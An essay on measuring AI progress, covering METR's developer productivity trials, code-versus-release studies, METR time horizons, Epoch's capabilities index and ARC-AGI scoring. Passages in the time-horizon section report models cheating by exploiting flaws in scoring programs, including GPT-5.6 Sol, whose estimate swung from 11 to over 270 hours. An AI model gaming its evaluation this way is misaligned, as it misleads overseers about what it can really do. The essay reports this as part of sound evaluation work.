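Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded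 their screens.

The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They described the tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so they couldn't choose easier ones for AI. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer in a simple comparison, but they also happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for this with the developers' time forecasts, METR estimated that allowing AI increased the time by 19%.

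### Forecast, feeling and measurement

After the trial, METR asked the developers how much AI had changed their working time. It also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
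| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

People usually quote the result as "19% slower", but it refers to time. A developer who takes 19% longer works about 16% more slowly.

The trial gives stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. The 95% interval for the measured result runs from +2% to +39%. Its lower end is close to zero, and one of METR's alternative methods gave a somewhat wider interval, so the evidence for a slowdown is not overwhelming. But even at +2%, the task in the table would take 102 minutes, well above the 80 minutes that the developers' estimate implies.

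The developers knew roughly how long each task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. They couldn't observe that time because they did each task only once. For tasks with screen recordings, the recordings showed a 25% increase in time with AI and the developers' own reports showed 24%, so bad timekeeping doesn't explain the misjudgement.

### Why experience did not correct them

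Programming tasks vary so much in length that a moderate time saving is almost impossible to notice. METR's interval gives a rough estimate of this variation. If one developer's tasks vary about as much as the whole group's did, that developer would need about 240 tasks, half of them without AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving. That is nearly 500 hours of work, all of it carefully recorded, and few people keep such records.

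When using AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output or doing nothing on screen. Some found this less tiring, which could make work feel faster, but another developer noticed no difference in effort. Becker and colleagues considered the evidence for this explanation unclear. They also found that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, which suggests that those developers benefited from it in some way.

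The slowdown itself needs an explanation too, since anyone who found AI unhelpful could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI made unwanted changes elsewhere in the code.
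- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as why a strange line of code had to stay.

The evidence for each cause is only suggestive, because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups. For example, the only developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to save about 25% of their time. A second developer later said that they had misreported their experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including their tasks reduced the group's estimated saving to roughly zero.

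The developers were much better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at estimating the size of the effect. Their forecasts predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

### A result from early 2025

The trial's sixteen developers knew their own projects unusually well, so they were not typical programmers, and most of their tasks were fairly short. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to most developers or to future AI. They thought AI might speed people up considerably on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

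The tools are also out of date. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, and by the following February Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI repeats the mistake Bowman found among researchers, who kept citing the weaknesses of old models. Developers may continue to misjudge how AI affects their speed, though, since better models don't make it any easier to know how long a task would have taken without them.

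### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) describes the new data as an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

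The main problem was that more developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

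Withholding tasks can hide a benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts four of them to 40 minutes and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 1,000 minutes to 760, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only seven tasks, whose total falls from 700 minutes to 640, and the measured saving is 9%.

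METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. This assumes developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial supports that assumption. The refusals are weaker evidence that AI saves a lot of time for the people who refused, because most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed down about three quarters of them.

The measurements also had problems. Some developers worked on another task while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

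METR now believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much. It is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, giving every participant the same tasks, and assigning each person to work either always with AI or always without it. The last option would stop people from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

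### Speed and value

Working faster doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more value. METR (2026) asked about both speed and value in a separate survey of 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the researcher might not have bothered, because it isn't important to the project.

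Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

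Survey respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable (the median) in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but a rise in remembered gains from 1.3 to 2 times in a year doesn't measure progress.

### From code to finished software

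An article from MIT Sloan quotes a professor who had heard that AI let people do in minutes what used to take a day. If such gains were common and applied to the whole job, people should be finishing more software. Several studies in 2026 looked for an increase in company and public records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which others usually review before merging it. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The requests also became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

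However, the raw figure also reflects everything else that changed at the company, so he and his colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, compared with coworkers whose use hadn't changed in the same month. They estimated in their main analysis that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Under two stricter methods, the average gain after adoption was only about 14% or 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. But developers chose when and how much to use AI, so some of the apparent benefit may come from productive people using it more.

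The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI helped little in large, mature projects. Both gains came in unusually good conditions, with no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

Meanwhile, the number of requests per reviewer doubled. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers later reversed about the same proportion of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out defects that nobody has noticed yet.

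In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work to later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each AI user with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately. They also applied the same method to tools without AI, to check whether a general change between the two years could look like an effect of AI.

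Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (software versions packaged for use). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not.

Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to do part of the work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for missing human work. A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that finished software depends equally on code and human work, and that both start at 1:

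> output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level, as commits did, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by 26%. But if AI also made the human part 2.8 times as productive, output would be 2.8 times as high.

Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the 30% as evidence that transformative change will be slow, but the same model predicts a sudden acceleration once AI is good at the last steps that people still do. The software company had already handed much of its reviewing to AI, though its records don't show whether the AI did it as well as people had.

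A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton also found that reviewing held up finished work. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* says the study covered more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that companies produced 30% more code after adopting AI agents, without a statistically significant increase in completed software. The average review time rose from 7 days to 10.5.

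### Felt speed as evidence about transformative AI

The coding-first route to transformative AI depends especially on how much AI speeds up the people who build it. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex and had AI models estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. The rise is consistent with a growing benefit from AI, but Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built different things.

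A skilled person's daily use can show that AI is able to do a particular job, where it goes wrong and which tasks it helps with most. A feeling of being faster adds much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer reports feeling faster with probability 0.9 if AI really saves experts time and 0.8 if it doesn't. Suppose also that AI saves them time with probability 0.9 if transformative AI is near and 0.6 if it is far:

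> probability of the report if near = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89
>
> probability of the report if far = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86

The likelihood ratio is 1.03, which raises a 30% belief in "near" to about 31%. A trial that established that AI really saved developers time would have a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and raise the same 30% belief to 39%.

Very large gains can be tested with far fewer tasks than small ones. By the same rough estimate that gave 240 tasks for a 20% saving, a developer who feels three times as fast could check with about a dozen tasks, flipping a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, as long as they include the tasks they would hate to do without it.

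## METR's time horizon and Epoch's capabilities index

A dozen timed tasks can show a developer whether today's tools help with their own work, but tracking AI over several years requires a scale that fits both weak and strong models. A single benchmark rarely provides one, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. METR and the research institute Epoch AI have each built a measure meant to stay useful for longer. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, while Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

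### How METR computes a horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The explanations on METR's regularly updated chart, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.
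2. The model attempts each task six times in a harness, and a program scores the results.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and rescore them.
4. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

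> probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten is as big a step as going from five hours to ten.

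A horizon of five hours describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### A five-hour horizon and five-minute failures

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points are enough to work out the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so:

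> k = ln 4 / ln (289 / 27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585
>
> success on a five-minute task = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.585 × ln (289 / 5))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.37)) ≈ 0.91

The same calculation gives the success rate at other lengths:

| Time for a skilled person | Success rate implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

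A model that can do half of all five-hour tasks would therefore fail about one in twelve five-minute tasks. Someone who tries a few short requests and sees one fail learns almost nothing about how well the model does on five-hour tasks.

Short tasks are also a poor way to detect progress, because a model can fail one even if the time horizon is doubling every few months. If the horizon doubled and k stayed the same, the failure rate on five-minute tasks would fall from 8.5% to 5.9%. A user would have to give each model about 1,500 such tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

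The 91% comes from a fitted curve, though, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported success rates of almost 100% on very short tasks. All of these tasks are well specified and have a clear right answer, so AI may do worse on a trick question typed into a phone than the curve implies.

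Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it examined the model's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose work resembles the tasks GPT-5 always failed would find the model useless for it, however often they tried.

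### The trend and its doubling times

In January 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. On the new set METR (2026) estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 per year. A forecast that extrapolates the trend depends more on which rate is chosen than on almost anything else.

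Time horizon estimates also depend on which tasks are used. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time even though the models were the same. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a mathematical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. According to its post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, that is less than six weeks of progress.

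By then the estimates were climbing faster than METR's staff had expected. In January, Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, while the long-run trend implied just under 20. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With ten months of the year left, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

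Fithian's flat stretch may explain part of the growth in time horizons since 2024, when they began doubling every 89 days. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement can raise a model's horizon more than tenfold. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. The flat stretch can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve, which took place on the steeper part of the scale.

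The human times are also a weak point because METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis did not test whether METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

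### Above 16 hours

METR needs tasks that the model usually fails in order to find where a curve crosses 50%, and it has nearly run out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The formula shows why. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks, and these are the longest tasks available. If k is 0.585, as for Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 171 hours. If k is 1, it is 64 hours. The data would hardly distinguish between these values of k. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

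Cheating caused even more trouble in June, when METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours, or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures must give the lowest figure and counting them as successes the highest, so the middle figure presumably leaves them out. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 11 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and none is obviously right, because a model that exploits the scoring program has not done the task but might have been able to.

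METR published its next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

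Epoch's index avoids the problem of running out of hard tasks by bringing in new benchmarks as models outgrow the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, treats each score as the result of two unknown numbers, the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

Both numbers are inferred from overlapping results. In an imaginary example with three models and two tests, each test has a steepness of 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so its ability is 2. B scores only 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be 4. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. B's results on both tests put A and C on the same scale, even though A and C never took the same test.

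Epoch's software does this for all the models and benchmarks at once to find the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce the known scores. As with Arena's ratings, the zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't correspond to any particular job or task. Errors in test sets also carry over into the index, although each benchmark is only part of it.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Publicly released models have therefore kept to the newer trend without clearly exceeding it.

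The two measures agree surprisingly well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of 8 points a year means the horizon doubles every seven and a half months, and a gain of 15 points a year means it doubles every four months. METR's own figures for the doubling time are about seven months over the long run and four months recently.

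This confirmation is less independent than it looks, because the rule comes from the models that METR measured, and both sets of results depend heavily on coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in those subjects. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, but the earlier data covered only about a year, so Epoch could easily have missed a change. Like Karpathy, Epoch connects this pattern with training on answers that a computer can check, and it cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

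### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR acknowledges this limit. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people, shifting goals and results that can't be scored automatically. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but time horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

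Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are so limited that they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects to the small and unrepresentative group of people METR timed, and he lists differences between its tasks and real ones that METR had itself described. Mistakes have serious consequences in very few of the tasks, and none involves dealing with another agent. These differences explain how an AI could have a long horizon and still be a bad shopping assistant. In March 2025, when horizons were already close to an hour, METR wrote that the best models couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. But Witkin overstates how little the results show. Even if the tasks are unrepresentative, a horizon that grows from four minutes to twelve hours in three years is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models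 stopped improving.

When the Mythos result came out, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI. The time horizon depends heavily on the standard. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to higher success rates gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure should not be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. METR says 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. Even a 50% success rate is useful in coding, where repeated attempts are easy to check, but not in buying flights.

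AI companies' internal figures now cover less tidy work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

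METR's formula gives a rough idea of the horizons these rates imply, if each range of lengths counts as a single length in the middle:

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon would have doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, so the two results support different views of progress. The 80% estimate is fragile because it comes from fitting a curve to two points and extending it far below two hours. But Naam, using OpenAI's monthly figures, also estimated about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the number to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He too found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly since June than METR's trend.

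Naam calculates that horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Some of that gap comes from measuring task length differently. He mentions estimates that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so the same task could count as five hours for METR and half an hour at OpenAI. That would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messier tasks. The gap may also arise partly because researchers give their agents more awkward problems as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress even among tasks of the same length.

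In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's developer trial had revealed a similar gap between benchmark scores and real work in early 2025.

### The same curves, different forecasts

A work-month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours that Mythos Preview reached in spring 2026. If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI would complete half of METR's month-long tasks by about mid-2027. If it doubles every seven months, AI would do so by spring 2028. Forecasting transformative AI from these dates requires a further assumption about work that METR doesn't measure, and people who accept the same curves disagree about what to assume.

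The case for fast progress relies on AI speeding up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figure: scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated from this that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, might be less than a year away.

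Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's many caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR was also not confident that there were no obstacles, and it gave very little weight to employees' reports of working up to 12 times as fast. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

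Naam instead argues that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a large part of it. If AI is causing the acceleration, better models should speed up progress further, but if spending is causing it, progress should slow when spending can't grow as quickly.

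The other disagreement is about whether the gap between tidy and messy work stays constant. Naam concedes that a constant gap, even a hundredfold one, would soon stop mattering, because a factor of 100 is less than seven doublings. If AI improves as fast on messy work as on METR's tasks, it will reach the same horizon on messy work a little over two years later. But if 80% horizons on real research double only every year and a half to two years, as the rough figures for OpenAI imply, a hundredfold increase takes a decade or more. Seven months of data from one company isn't enough to tell which is right.

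These two readings give very different likelihood ratios. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone who thinks that skill at checkable tasks carries over to research might expect a four-month doubling time with probability 0.6 if transformative AI is near and 0.2 if it is far. The ratio is 3, which raises a 30% belief in "near" to 56%. Someone who thinks that AI was always going to master such tasks first might say 0.6 and 0.5, for a ratio of 1.2, which raises the same belief to 34%. As with the missing shopping assistant, the two people differ in what they expected beforehand, which here depends on how much research consists of the kind of task METR can score.

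METR's November tasks are a first attempt to find out. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own job. METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. If models start to produce evaluations that METR's staff would use, someone with his views will find that much harder to explain than another doubling on software tasks. Choosing what is worth testing is close to the ability that the fast reading requires and that, on the slow reading, models will lack for years.

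## ARC-AGI and the audits of coding benchmarks

METR's time horizon and Epoch's index are only as good as the tasks they draw on. Models may have seen the answers in training, or a scoring program may reject correct work. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to avoid both problems by using very simple material. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives their design rule as "easy for humans, hard for AI", which applies Moravec's paradox to test design. People choose riddles for chatbots in much the same way, but less systematically.

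The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

### Puzzles with hidden answers

The puzzles in versions 1 and 2 consist of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually two to five, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and must then apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle shown in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. If the rectangle with two holes is green, for example, every shape with two holes should be green. The solver has to count the holes and realise that the rectangles stand for something else, but doesn't need any facts about the world.

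Every puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation keeps secret the puzzles it uses for official scores. It paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Individual attempts at a test grid succeeded about two thirds of the time, so this selection doesn't mean a typical person can solve every puzzle.

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a score Chollet and colleagues regarded as noise. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90%, according to Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

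ARC Prize reports cost as well as accuracy. On version 1, a preview of o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000 per puzzle. Accuracy alone would not show that the 12-point gain required spending a hundred times as much per puzzle.

Secrecy did not fully protect the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a company could prepare for them without seeing the hidden ones. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating the process millions of times if necessary. The foundation believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, used the numbers that ARC files assign to colours without being given them. This shows that Gemini had learned the format,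 but not how much of its score came from that.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, has 135 small games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and players have to experiment to learn how these behave. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

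The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 secret. It made the secret games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practice would be less useful. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it.

The score for each level depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human reference player:

> level score = (human's actions / model's actions)²

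A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human reference player gets 1%, and later levels count for more than early ones. A model could therefore score about 8% by finishing every game with three and a half times as many actions as the reference player, or by playing about as efficiently as people but rarely getting past the first level. Romero took GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, but the score doesn't measure the share of games solved.

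The record on the secret games rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure is weak evidence about the state of AI in March, because the foundation designed the benchmark so that models of the time would fail it. The figure was also unstable. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but a month later the foundation's revised paper ranked Opus first. The speed of the rise is more informative. Models took about five years to beat version 1, while the top score on version 3 rose from almost zero to 62.7% in six months.

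### One model, two scores

On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published a second score for it, 99.9%. The difference came from the harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. These are some of the results:

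| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the better memory, Astra did far better at the "none" setting than it did at maximum effort without it.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July, as it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI switched on the two memory features. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the model also lost access to the oldest moves.

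Headlines can easily omit these details. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol was tested on the easier public games and Opus 5 on the secret ones. In September, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

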